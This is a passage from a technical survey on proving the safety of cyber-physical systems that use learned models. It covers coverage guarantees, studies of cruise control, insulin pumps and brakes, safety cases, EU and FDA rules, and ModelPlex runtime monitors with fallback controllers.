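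Huang and colleagues note that the method requires knowing the ratios between the two distributions. A cruder version needs only an upper limit on those ratios. For example, if no kind of run is more than four times as common in use as in the data, 98% coverage on the data means at least 92% coverage in use. Neither version helps with conditions missing from the data, such as a frozen window, because there are no such runs to weight.

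Another option is to add a margin that holds for every controller. Huang and colleagues prove that if the model error adds at most ρ to any run's score, raising the threshold by 2ρ preserves the guarantee for all starting states and inputs in the allowed sets. One ρ covers the case where model error cancelled some of the noise during calibration, and the other covers the case where it adds to the noise in use. If the heater's largest recorded one-step error is 0.2 degrees and the learned flow is wrong by at most 0.05, the bound becomes 0.2 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.3 degrees, well below the 1.1 that the proof tolerates.

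The margin does not cover a change in the noise, such as people opening a window more often in summer. It also does not cover a misplaced guard, so the engineer should first widen the guards, as in the previous section, and then calibrate the margin only for the error that remains.

The value of ρ must hold at every state and input that a controller could choose, including those missing from the data. Huang and colleagues leave estimating ρ from data to future work. For now, an engineer has to derive it from physical knowledge or from an assumption about how fast the true flow can change between samples.

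## Three applications: cruise control, insulin delivery and brakes

Researchers learned the controller in the cruise control study, the plant in the brake study, and both in the insulin study, partly from a device that patients were already using. The choice of what to learn affects which assumptions remain after the proof.

### Cruise control learned from human drivers

An adaptive cruise controller sets a car's acceleration so that it follows the car in front at a safe distance. Lin and colleagues wanted one that drives like a person, so in 2019 they learned it from highway recordings. It has three inputs: the gap, the difference in speed, and the car's own speed. The learning algorithm works in four steps:

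1. Group the recorded inputs into ten clusters and replace each reading with the label of the nearest cluster centre. Each recording becomes a sequence of events with the times between them.
2. Learn a timed automaton that reproduces these sequences.
3. Group states that occur in similar sequences into modes.
4. Fit an equation for the acceleration to the data in each mode.

The equation is C₁·Δv + C₂·(Δx − D), where Δv is the leading car's speed minus the follower's, Δx is the gap between them, and D is a desired gap that grows with the follower's speed.

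SpaceEx accepts only linear guards, but the learned guards depend on squared distances. A reading x belongs to centre m_i if ‖x − m_i‖² ≤ ‖x − m_j‖² for every other centre m_j. Expanding both sides cancels ‖x‖² and leaves a linear condition:

2(m_j − m_i)·x ≤ ‖m_j‖² − ‖m_i‖².

Each event therefore corresponds to a region with flat sides, and the translation adds no error. A program by Lin and colleagues did the translation, producing a SpaceEx model of about 1,500 lines.

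The learned automaton also had gaps, because in many states the drivers had met only some of the ten events. Lin and colleagues added a transition back to the initial state for each missing event in a neighbouring region. This is a design decision about the controller, valid if the car's software does the same, whereas in a plant model it would be a guess about the world. Leaving out distant regions assumes that the inputs never jump, but they would if another car cut in.

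### Why the cruise controller passed

The learned controller alone was not collision-free. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which contained no near-collisions. They also calculate that a single-mode version brakes at only 1.68 m/s² in the worst case, although the car can brake at 4 m/s².

They then added a rule that brakes at full strength when the follower would reach the leading car's present position in less than a set time, for instance two seconds on a highway. With this rule, SpaceEx found no collision in highway or urban traffic. It also found none for a "random follower" with the same rule, which can have any acceleration within the car's limits and so represents every possible controller. The safety proof therefore depends on the braking rule and would hold whatever the algorithm had learned.

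The highway result can be checked by hand. The leading car never drops below 22 m/s and the follower never exceeds 33 m/s, so the gap shrinks by at most 11 metres per second. The gap can shrink only while the follower is faster than 22 m/s, so a two-second rule starts braking when at least 44 metres remain. Braking at 4 m/s² then removes the speed difference within 2.75 seconds, while the gap shrinks by at most about 15 metres.

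The result also depends heavily on the limits set for the leading car. If a leading car at 22 m/s brakes to a standstill just as a follower 66 metres behind starts braking from 33 m/s, the leading car stops after about 61 metres and the follower after 136, so they collide. The highway model excludes this case because its leading car never goes below 22 m/s. It also starts every run with a gap of 150 metres, the range of the radar, so it does not include a car that pulls in 10 metres ahead.

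A second rule brakes when the gap is less than v·33/(2·4) metres, where v is the follower's speed. At 33 m/s this is 136 metres, enough to stop behind a stationary car. The rule uses 33v in place of the v² in the exact stopping distance because SpaceEx needs a linear condition. Lin and colleagues advise against this rule for normal driving because such large gaps cause traffic jams.

They also left reaction delays out of the model, because SpaceEx cannot refer to values from the past. On the highway, a one-second delay would add at most 11 metres to the distance needed, which still fits within the 44-metre gap. In urban traffic, the speeds can differ by 19 m/s, so braking takes about 45 metres, but a two-second rule at 22 m/s gives an initial gap of only 44 metres. The urban rule therefore needs a slightly longer headway even without a delay.

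Learning made the driving more human-like. Lin and colleagues simulated complete trips behind recorded leading cars and compared them with what the human drivers had done. The table gives each controller's error, and a lower error means more human-like driving.

| Controller | Without the headway rule | With the headway rule |
|---|---|---|
| Learned automaton, several modes | 0.1083 | 0.1037 |
| Learned automaton, one mode | 0.1124 | 0.1089 |
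| Conventional controller | 0.1387 | 0.1391 |
| Neural network | 0.3451 | 0.2411 |

With the rule, the automaton with several modes had about a quarter less error than the conventional controller. A single mode did almost as well, so switching between modes added little accuracy. Lin and colleagues suggest using unsafe runs found by the model checker to improve the learning.

### Insulin delivery: learning from a device in use

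An artificial pancreas treats type 1 diabetes, in which the body no longer makes insulin. A sensor measures the patient's glucose every five minutes, and a controller sets the rate of an insulin pump. Glucose should stay between 70 and 180 mg/dl. Very low values can cause coma or death, and prolonged high values damage the body.

Lamrani (2020), in *Operational Safety Verification of AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, set out to learn an automaton from recordings of such a device in use and compare it with the certified design. The simplest version describes the patient by the Bergman minimal model:

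dG/dt = −X·G + k₁(G_b − G)

dX/dt = −k₂X + k₃(I − I_b)

dI/dt = −nI + k₄u

Here G is the glucose level, I is the insulin in the blood, X is the effect of insulin in the tissues, and u is the pump rate. G_b and I_b are resting values. The controller has three modes. The pump rate is 5 for glucose up to 120 mg/dl, a linear function of glucose between 120 and 180, and 50 from 180 upwards.

Lamrani's first algorithm recovered the three modes from simulated traces and placed the thresholds at 118.07 and 177.1 mg/dl. The errors in these thresholds may come from sampling, since falling glucose has already passed a threshold by the time a reading shows the switch. The algorithm failed on recordings from a real pump because it treated every sudden change of slope in the insulin rate as a switch, whereas the real controller often changed modes smoothly and varied its output within a mode.

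A later version compares the distribution of readings in two neighbouring time windows and looks for peaks in the difference. Lamrani, Banerjee and Gupta, in *Toward Operational Safety Verification Via Hybrid Automata Mining*, applied it to one patient. The glucose readings and meals came from a study with the Mayo Clinic, and a simulator supplied the insulin variables, which no sensor measures. The algorithm cut the traces into 12 segments, grouped them into three modes, and recovered

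dG/dt = −X·G − 0.03G + 2.9.

With the unrounded coefficients and no insulin effect, the glucose level in this equation settles at 92 mg/dl, a plausible resting value. But Lamrani notes that the simulator uses the same glucose model, so recovering the equation is weak evidence that it describes a real patient. The method also assumes noise-free traces.

### Four possible verdicts and an undocumented controller

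Lamrani and colleagues assume the certified model is safe and compare its reachable set with the learned automaton's. The comparison has four possible outcomes.

| Learned automaton's reachable set | Verdict |
|---|---|
| contains the certified model's set and no unsafe state | safe |
| only partly covers the certified model's set and contains no unsafe state | uncertain, more data needed |
| overlaps the unsafe states by less than the learning error | uncertain |
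| overlaps the unsafe states by more than the learning error | unsafe |

The two reachable sets were almost identical for the patient in the study. The abstract mentions a scenario with a clear safety violation, but the evaluation doesn't describe one. An unsafe system appears only as the last of these possible outcomes.

The "safe" verdict does not guarantee that the real pump is safe, because the learned reachable set can contain the certified one while the pump does something that neither model includes. The last two verdicts require a bound on how far learning errors can shift the reachable set. Lamrani leaves that analysis to future work and measures accuracy by root mean square error, which does not limit the largest error.

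The larger data set came from 60 people who used the Medtronic MiniMed 670G over three months. The 670G was the first commercial system of this kind in the United States. The data set contains sensor readings, meals announced by patients, and insulin doses. Lamrani learned six candidate automata with two to seven modes. The best had two modes and switched to the second when the patient announced a meal. Its insulin rate on five test days had an average root mean square error of about 0.00008 units per hour.

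That accuracy is weak evidence that the model captures rare events. The clustering step detects a switch only if the data contain at least ten examples of it, so the model omits a mode that the pump enters nine times. The 670G can suspend insulin when it predicts low glucose, but the best automaton has no separate mode for this. In another candidate, the guard for a switch at a meal was set to the size of the smallest meal in its group of examples, so a smaller meal would not trigger the switch.

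Lamrani's main finding was that the controller described in the US regulator's certification documents matched the first part of the recorded data but not the rest. Lamrani then found that the manufacturer had applied for a patent on a self-tuning part that the documents did not mention. At the end of each time window, this part can multiply the controller's gains by 1 + α, which changes how strongly the controller responds to glucose.

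Lamrani reproduced 200 minutes of one patient's data by trying values of α between −5 and 15. But she chose the values to fit the data, and any α below −1 would reverse the controller's response. The result makes self-tuning a plausible explanation but does not establish it or show that the pump is unsafe. If the explanation is right, premise 2 fails for the controller, so a proof about the documented controller does not cover the pump that patients wear.

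### Later work on glucose control

The 2021 journal version, *Operational Data-Driven Feedback for Safety Evaluation of Agent-Based Cyber-Physical Systems*, proposes sending data from devices in use back to the manufacturing process. In *A Hybrid Automata Approach for Monitoring the Patient in the Loop*, Beneyto, Puig and colleagues (2021) point out that the patient is both the plant and one of its operators. Patients may have to announce meals and exercise, and Beneyto and colleagues use a hybrid automaton to monitor this part of the system for faults.

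An unannounced meal leaves the controller in the wrong mode. In *Detection of Deployment Operational Deviations for Safety and Security*, Ngabonziza, Banerjee and Gupta (2026) try to detect such meals by turning glucose and insulin readings into images and training a separate classifier for each patient. Only five of the 12 patients who completed the original study had enough data, with 7 to 18 snacks each. Each snack supplied 26 to 30 images on average. Images from the same snack are not independent, so 310 snack images from one patient are evidence from only 11 snacks.

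*Glycemic Safety Tube* (2026) takes another approach, with a controller that provably keeps glucose within limits for every patient whose parameters lie in a given set, under worst-case meals and limits on the pump. The controller needs no model of the individual patient, but someone has to know that the patient belongs to the set. It was tested on the Bergman model and a more detailed simulator with 13 state variables.

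*Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference* (2020) instead gives a statistical guarantee that glucose in a simulator stays below an upper limit for a day. It divides the possible conditions, such as meal times and sizes, into regions and assesses each separately.

### Brakes: one model for many conditions

In their brake study, Lützow and colleagues modelled a front brake on a test bench. A hydraulic unit receives a requested pressure and, after a delay of 0.14 seconds, brings the caliper close to it. The caliper presses the pads against the disk, and the braking torque is

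torque = piston area × friction radius × friction coefficient × pressure.

The researchers recorded eight tests, T1 to T8. Each consisted of a series of gentler brakings to condition the surfaces, then one hard braking from 100 km/h at a requested pressure of 54 bar. They recorded 1.5 seconds of each hard braking. The tests differed in temperature and in whether the surfaces were dry, wet or corroded.

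An ordinary model without uncertainty did not fit all these conditions. When the researchers fitted its parameters to each test separately, the factor for how fast the pressure responds ranged from 2.2 to 4.1. A single fit to T3 through T8 had a mean squared pressure error of 0.175, which is 8 to 17 times the errors of the separate fits. Dividing the conditions into classes would give 96 combinations, each needing its own model.

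Lützow and colleagues instead kept the single fit and made it reachset conformant. They added a disturbance to each of its six fitted parameters and calculated the smallest bounds that covered T3 to T8. Only three bounds were above zero: ±1.30 on the response factor, ±0.63 on the pressure reading and ±0.27 on the torque reading. The resulting model also covered T1 and T2, which the researchers had left out of the identification.

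Two successful checks are weak evidence. With six scaling factors and six tests, the formula in the previous section guarantees an expected coverage of only 1 − 6/7, or 14%. Reaching 95% would take 119 tests. The formula also assumes that the nominal model came from other data, but here it came from the same six tests. Lützow and colleagues say that eight tests are too few for a useful guarantee and that future tests would also need more varied conditions and inputs.

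The researchers also claim that one model can cover all hardware variants, but every test used the same disk and pad. They argue that an engineer can replace the fixed delay and piston area with ranges and run a single reachability analysis over them. This handles the two values that appear in the equations, but the researchers note that the fitted parameters also change with the hardware, and the bounds on those parameters come from one brake.

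### Updating the model after a design change

The researchers also tested a design change by doubling a gain in the pressure controller and recording one new test, T9. The old model did not fully cover the faster rise in pressure between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds.

The researchers updated the old uncertainty set instead of starting again from all the data. The update finds the smallest new set that covers the new test and contains λ times the old set, with λ between 0 and 1. Setting λ = 1 keeps everything the old model covered, which is suitable if the system has not changed, while λ = 0 ignores the old data. The researchers chose 0.99 because a single new test is too little to justify discarding the others. The bound on the response factor grew from 1.30 to 1.71, and the bound on the torque reading grew from 0.27 to 0.73.

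At λ = 0.99, a bound can shrink by at most 1% per update, so an unnecessarily large bound would take at least 69 updates to halve. The updated model covers T9 by construction, but one test is not enough to usefully estimate the probability that the model will cover the next. Before there are any new measurements, an engineer can only enlarge the old set by judgement and check whether the safety proof still holds.

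### Composing models of the parts

Lützow and colleagues fitted a neural network with 16 hidden neurons to the hydraulic unit. The network predicts the next pressure from the last ten measured and ten requested pressures. The researchers added 18 possible disturbances but needed only two of these disturbances to cover all eight tests. The network's reachable sets were wider than those of the physical model.

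They also identified a friction model that predicts torque from pressure, with three possible disturbances. Connecting the two gives a model from requested pressure to torque, although nobody identified it as a whole. Let S₁ be the real hydraulic unit and S₂ the real friction pair, and let M₁ and M₂ be their reachset-conformant models. The proof that the combination is conformant has three steps:

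1. M₁ covers S₁, so the real pressure at each time lies in M₁'s reachable set.
2. M₂ receives that whole set as its input, so the real pressure is among the inputs.
3. M₂ covers S₂ for every input, so its reachable set contains the real torque.

For parts that work in parallel, the argument applies to each part, and the engineer then combines their reachable sets. In a feedback loop, where a part's output returns as its own input, the proof goes forward one time step at a time, which works if each input depends only on earlier outputs. Any system built from these three kinds of connection conforms if its parts do. The connections may be uncertain, for example because of sensor error, if the engineer knows a set that contains the error.

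A reachset-conformant model may contain every real value without being able to produce the real sequence, like the constant model of a sine wave described earlier. If M₂ depended on the change in pressure, feeding it single runs of M₁ in step 2 could therefore miss a real drop. The proof avoids this by letting M₂'s input take any value in M₁'s reachable set at each time step, regardless of earlier values. This makes no difference for the brake, because the torque depends only on the pressure at the same moment.

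The coverage guarantees combine by addition. A run can escape the combined model only if at least one part's model fails to cover it, so the probability of a miss is at most the sum of the parts' probabilities. This holds even if the misses are related. If part i has d_i scaling factors and every part has n tests, then

expected coverage ≥ 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + … )/(n + 1).

Fitting all the factors jointly on the complete system would give the same bound. The tests of each part must resemble the conditions inside the system, so the friction tests have to use pressures like those the real hydraulic unit delivers. The losses in coverage also add up, so ten parts with 98% coverage each guarantee only 80% together.

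With 21 factors (18 + 3) and eight tests, the bound for the combined brake model is negative, so it guarantees nothing. A 95% guarantee would require 419 tests. The combined model also predicted torque less precisely than the physical model, which Lützow and colleagues had calibrated as a whole.

Analysing parts separately reduces the work. If a system has five parts with four variants each, an engineer can analyse 20 parts instead of 1,024 complete systems, and can start before the parts are assembled. However, the brake tests include no limit on torque or stopping distance, so the study provides a model for a safety proof but not the proof itself.

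### What each study learned, proved and assumed

Only the cruise control study went from data to a safety verdict. This was possible because its braking rule and limits on traffic were written by hand.

| | Cruise control | Insulin delivery | Brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from data | the controller | the controller's modes and the patient's glucose equation | pressure and friction models, and the size of their uncertainty |
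| Proved or computed | no collision, once the controller has the braking rule | nearly identical reachable sets for the learned and the certified model, for one patient | a conformant whole results from conformant parts |
| Assumed | the leading car keeps to its speed limits, nobody cuts in, reactions are immediate, and the software matches the automaton | the traces have no noise, the simulated insulin values are right, and the certified model is safe | future brakings resemble the recorded ones, and new hardware changes only the numbers with ranges |
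| Still missing | a check of the traffic limits against real traffic | a bound on how learning errors change the reachable set | enough tests for a useful coverage guarantee, and a safety limit to verify |

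## Using the proof in a safety argument and checking its assumptions in operation

The studies of cruise control, insulin delivery and brakes each depended on assumptions that no proof could remove. Engineers collect such assumptions in a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The proof about the model is one piece of that evidence. Other evidence has to show that the model covers the real system, that the sensors and software work as assumed, and that the safety limit is correct.

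### A safety case for the heater

Suppose an engineer has 200 independent one-day recordings from the kind of house where the heater will run. The model's one-step prediction error never exceeds 0.2 degrees in these recordings, and none of them includes an open window. The engineer claims that the room stays between 17 and 23 degrees on at least 98% of days, and that on the remaining days a backup heater takes over in time. The argument has seven parts.

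| Part | Statement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Model proof | With disturbances of up to 0.2 degrees, the two-mode model stays between 17.9 and 22.1 forever | the invariant, checked by a theorem prover |
| Coverage | The model covers a new day with probability at least 98% (confidence 98.2%) | the 200 recordings, which the engineer did not use to fit the flows or thresholds |
| Conditions of use | Days in use resemble the recorded days | records of season, house type and occupancy |
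| Sensor | Each reading is within 0.1 degrees of the room temperature | calibration at installation and every year |
| Software | The thermostat switches at 19 and 21 and reads the room once a minute | code review, tests around the thresholds, timing logs |
| Safety limit | 17 to 23 degrees is safe for the people in the room | medical advice for the occupants |
| Backup | If the room departs from the model, the backup heater takes over in time | a proof about the backup, and a test with an open window |

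About seven days a year are uncovered, so the claim depends heavily on the backup. A simple alarm isn't enough to support that part of the argument, as shown below.

### What a proof adds to testing

A test checks one run, while the heater's proof covers every starting temperature in an interval and every sequence of disturbances within the bound. This coverage matters most when an accident requires a rare combination of conditions. For example, three independent conditions that are each present in one minute out of 20 coincide in about one minute out of 8,000. Random testing could easily miss the combination, but a reachability tool includes it as long as the model contains all three conditions.

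The proof cannot show that the limit is right, and it still succeeds if 17 degrees is too cold for a newborn baby. Xiang, Musau and colleagues (2018), in *Verification for Machine Learning, Autonomy, and Neural Networks Survey*, doubt that anyone will ever write a formal specification for every behaviour of a complex autonomous system. They also think it is unrealistic to verify all of its parts, because the computation typically grows exponentially with the system's size. They therefore see monitoring during operation as one of the most promising approaches.

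The proof also cannot show that the sensor works. A thermometer mounted above the radiator might read 20 degrees while the far side of the room is at 16. The invariant would hold for the readings even though the far side was too cold.

Software can also differ from the model. Suppose a thermostat is proved safe with thresholds of 19 and 21, but its software rounds each reading to the nearest degree. It then effectively switches at 19.5 and 20.5, which happen to be safe but aren't the thresholds in the proof. *From Timed Automata to Go* calls the step from a verified model to reliable running software a major challenge, especially when the software has to work with older, unverified code. Even a formula that a theorem prover has approved may not be ready to run, because it contains calculations with real numbers, which a computer can't generally carry out exactly (*Verified Execution for Differential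 Dynamic Logic*).

### What rules and standards ask for

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for high-risk AI systems, including risk management, data governance, logging, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates are:

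- 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, such as safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity;
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval under other EU laws, such as many medical devices.

An insulin pump with a learned controller would probably fall under the 2028 date. Most of the Act does not apply directly to cars and aircraft, but the European Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes rules for those sectors. The amendment extends a similar arrangement to machinery, including industrial robot arms, and the Commission must add matching AI requirements to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028.

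The Act requires testing against metrics and thresholds that the provider sets in advance. It does not require a reachability proof or give special credit for one, but a provider could include a proof in the technical documentation as evidence of robustness.

Industry-specific standards and guidance come closer to the problem of a learned model. ISO 21448 (2022) covers harm caused by road vehicles when no part has failed, for example because the designers did not foresee a traffic situation. In the heater's safety case, the equivalent is a model that does not cover the real system. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends the safety argument to AI components in road vehicles. In a 2024 concept paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for "learning assurance", meaning evidence that the learning process was sound and that the result generalises to new data. The US Food and Drug Administration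 recommends a safety case in its 2014 guidance on infusion pumps.

None of these documents requires a reachability proof. In aviation, a supplement called DO-333 lets formal analysis replace some tests of ordinary software. The analysis counts as evidence that the software meets its requirements, but it does not help to show that a learned model matches an aircraft.

### Checking each step against the model

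A runtime monitor that only checks whether the room is still between 17 and 23 degrees raises its alarm after the harm has begun. Mitsch and Platzer (2018) point out in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* that ordinary software can often stop and recover when a check fails, but a physical system cannot go back in time and try something else.

Their method, ModelPlex, instead checks whether the verified model allows the latest step. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, derive the check from the model as follows:

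1. Prove that the model is safe, using an invariant. In the logic of KeYmaera X, this is a statement of the form [α]P, which covers every run.
2. Write down the condition that at least one run of the model leads from the previous state x to the new state x⁺. The logic expresses this as ⟨α⟩(x = x⁺), where ⟨α⟩P means that P holds after some run of α.
3. Use the theorem prover to turn this condition into plain arithmetic on x and x⁺, with a proof that the arithmetic implies the original condition.
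4. During operation, insert the measured values and evaluate the formula.

All the difficult reasoning happens before the machine runs. For the heater with disturbances of up to 0.2 degrees, the formula accepts a step in either of two cases:

- the heater is on, x < 21, and |x⁺ − (0.9x + 3)| ≤ 0.2;
- the heater is off, x > 19, and |x⁺ − (0.9x + 1)| ≤ 0.2.

The invariant proof uses these facts. If the room starts between 17.9 and 22.1 degrees and every step passes, the room is still in that range.

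Suppose somebody opens the window, which cools the room by a further 2 degrees a minute. The table shows when three checks would first raise an alarm in each of two runs. In one run, the heater is on and the room is at 20.9 degrees when the window opens. In the other, the heater is off and the room is at 19.1 degrees.

| Check | Heater on, room at 20.9 | Heater off, room at 19.1 |
|---|---|---|
| The model allows the step | minute 1, at 19.81 | minute 1, at 16.19 |
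| The room is in the invariant, 17.9 to 22.1 | minute 4, at 17.15 | minute 1, at 16.19 |
| The room is between 17 and 23 | minute 5, at 16.44 | minute 1, at 16.19 |

With the heater on, the step check raises the alarm while the room is still safe at 19.81 degrees, because the model predicted 21.81. The first unsafe reading comes four minutes later. With the heater off, every check is too late because the room is already unsafe at the first reading after the window opens.

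Mitsch and Platzer's 2016 paper also shows why a monitor should check the physics as well as the controller's commands. In a simulation, a controller adjusted the flow into a water tank every two seconds. At 4 seconds, it chose an inflow that could have overfilled the tank, and a check on its commands replaced that inflow with a safe action. Between 12 and 14 seconds, the command was acceptable but an unexpected extra inflow raised the water level, which only the check against the complete model detected.

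The checks seem to need little computing time. On an ordinary 2.4 GHz processor, KeYmaera X generated a check on the controller's commands in 0.3 seconds for the water tank, 3.3 seconds for a cruise controller and 23.4 seconds for a ground robot. The formulas contained 12, 78 and 108 arithmetic, comparison and logical operators. Mitsch and Platzer did not measure the load during operation, but a processor can evaluate formulas of this size in a tiny fraction of a second. Checks of the complete model can be much larger. An older version of the method produced a formula with 19,850 operators for a system that enforces speed limits.

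### A fallback that takes over in time

An alarm must trigger a safe action. The Simplex architecture, which Seto and colleagues described in 1998, combines an unverified complex controller with a verified simple one. The complex controller normally runs the machine, and a switch hands control to the simple one when necessary. Platzer explains that ModelPlex monitors can act as the switch but, unlike the Simplex switch, come with a correctness proof and also check the physical part of the model.

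The heater's ordinary thermostat can't serve as the fallback, because its heating element is too weak to hold the room at a safe temperature with the window open. Suppose the designer installs a backup element that adds 3 degrees a minute instead of 2. A simple rule turns it on below 20.5 degrees and off from 20.5 upwards. The interval from 17 to 23 degrees is then an invariant, whether the window is open or shut and with disturbances of up to 0.2 degrees:

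- From 17 to 20.5 degrees, the backup is on and the next reading is between 17.1 and 22.65.
- From 20.5 to 23 degrees, it is off and the next reading is between 17.25 and 21.9.

The backup therefore works if it takes over before the room leaves the safe range. If the room is at 19.1 degrees with the heater off when the window opens, an alarm raised after that comes too late for the backup to keep the room in range.

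ModelPlex has another kind of check for such cases, a prediction monitor. Before each command takes effect, it asks whether the next state would still be in the invariant if the physics deviated from the model by a stated amount. Here the deviation is the open window. The monitor accepts the thermostat's commands under these conditions:

- Off is acceptable from about 20.2 degrees upwards, because 0.9 · 20.2 − 1 − 0.2 is about 17.
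- Ordinary heating is acceptable between 18 and 22 degrees.

In all other cases, the backup rule determines the action. At 19.1 degrees the monitor rejects "off" and the backup heats the room, so if the window opens during the next minute, the room is still at about 19.2 degrees when that minute ends. The backup part of the safety case now holds, provided that no draught removes more than 2 extra degrees a minute. Mitsch and Platzer stress that a bound like this is unavoidable, because no controller can guarantee safety against unlimited deviations.

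The drawback is a warmer house, since the heater can no longer stay off between 19 and 20.2 degrees. A window sensor might cost less, and so might more frequent readings, which would give an ordinary alarm time to work. The designer could also discard the thermostat and use the backup rule all the time. A backup is worth the added complexity only if the main controller offers something the backup does not, such as lower energy use.

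A fallback that takes over too readily wastes much of what the main controller can do. Xiang and colleagues describe a version of Simplex by Stanley Bak and others that computes reachable sets while the machine runs. Each computation takes tens of milliseconds and returns an over-approximation that improves with more time. These more precise predictions let the main controller keep working in situations where a fixed rule would already have switched to the fallback.

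### Sensor error and false alarms

The monitor described so far works as if each reading were exact. Mitsch and Platzer extend ModelPlex to sensors with a known maximum error. The extended monitor checks whether the step is possible for any true values within that error of the two readings.

This makes slow changes harder to detect. Suppose the thermometer can be wrong by 0.1 degrees and a worn heating element leaves the room 0.3 degrees colder than predicted after each minute of heating. The 0.3-degree error exceeds the model's bound of 0.2. But errors in the two readings could account for another 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.19 degrees, so the monitor accepts deviations up to 0.39 degrees and raises no alarm.

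The monitor can solve this problem by also using earlier readings. After two minutes of heating, the shortfall is 0.3 + 0.27 = 0.57 degrees. The model's disturbances can account for at most 0.38 of this and the sensor for about 0.18, or 0.56 in total. A monitor that tracks all the true temperatures consistent with past readings would therefore raise the alarm at the second reading. Mitsch and Platzer's 2018 paper proves that such a monitor preserves the invariant, assuming that the sensor never exceeds its stated error. A broken thermometer violates that assumption, so the safety case needs separate evidence about sensor faults.

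False alarms are the opposite problem. If a learned model covers 98% of days, a monitor built from it may raise an alarm on as many as 2% of days, even though the room is in no danger on most of them. With one heater, this is up to about seven alarms a year, which is tolerable if the backup only uses some extra energy, but not if it is an emergency stop on a motorway. Widening the model reduces the alarms but uses up safety margin. Mitsch and Platzer recommend including the expected sensor errors and disturbances in the verified model, and they treat frequent alarms as a sign that the model needs revision.

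### When the system changes

A change to the machine needs no new proof if the verified model already allowed everything the changed machine can do. Lützow and colleagues use this in product development, where later stages mostly settle choices that the early model left open. The heater proof in an earlier section covers any lower threshold between 19.00 and 19.98 and any upper threshold between 20.10 and 21.09, so a software update that moves the thresholds to 19.5 and 20.5 needs no new proof.

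A monitor on the commands allows even larger changes to the controller. With the window shut and disturbances of up to 0.2 degrees, the room stays between 17 and 23 degrees as long as the heater is on whenever the room is below 18 and off whenever it is above 22. If a monitor enforced these two rules, a learned thermostat could retrain itself every night without a new proof.

Other changes look harmless but invalidate the proof. Suppose an update makes the thermostat measure the room temperature every two minutes to save battery power. The flows and thresholds stay the same, but the system is no longer safe. If the heater is on and the room is just below 21 degrees at one reading, two minutes of heating take the room to almost 22.71, and disturbances can add 0.38, so the room can exceed 23 degrees. If the heater is off and the room is just above 19, the room can fall to about 16.91 before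 the next reading.

Wear can gradually weaken the heating element. If the room becomes 0.5 degrees colder than predicted after each minute of heating, the monitor raises frequent alarms. The engineer can repeat the proof with a disturbance bound of 0.5, and it succeeds with an invariant from 17.6 to 22.4 degrees. The 98% coverage figure does not carry over to the worn heater, because the 200 recordings behind it came from a heater with a new element. As in the brake study, the wider bound rests on the engineer's judgement until new recordings support it. Claiming 98% coverage again would require recordings from 200 independent days.

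Monitors can supply some of this evidence because they record every departure from the model in real use. If 1,000 independent heater-days pass without an alarm, the coverage is at least 99.7% with 95% confidence. Heaters in the same town are not independent, though, because a cold spell affects all of them at once.

Changes can also have legal consequences. Under the European Union's 2026 amendment, a high-risk system already on the market before the new dates generally has to meet the new duties only if its design changes significantly. The provider must then comply in full, which includes a new conformity assessment. In the United States, makers of AI-enabled medical devices can agree in advance with the Food and Drug Administration on certain future changes and the tests each change must pass. For a learned controller, such an agreement could state the range of commands the proof covers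 and the number of new recordings the manufacturer will collect before it relies on a coverage figure again.
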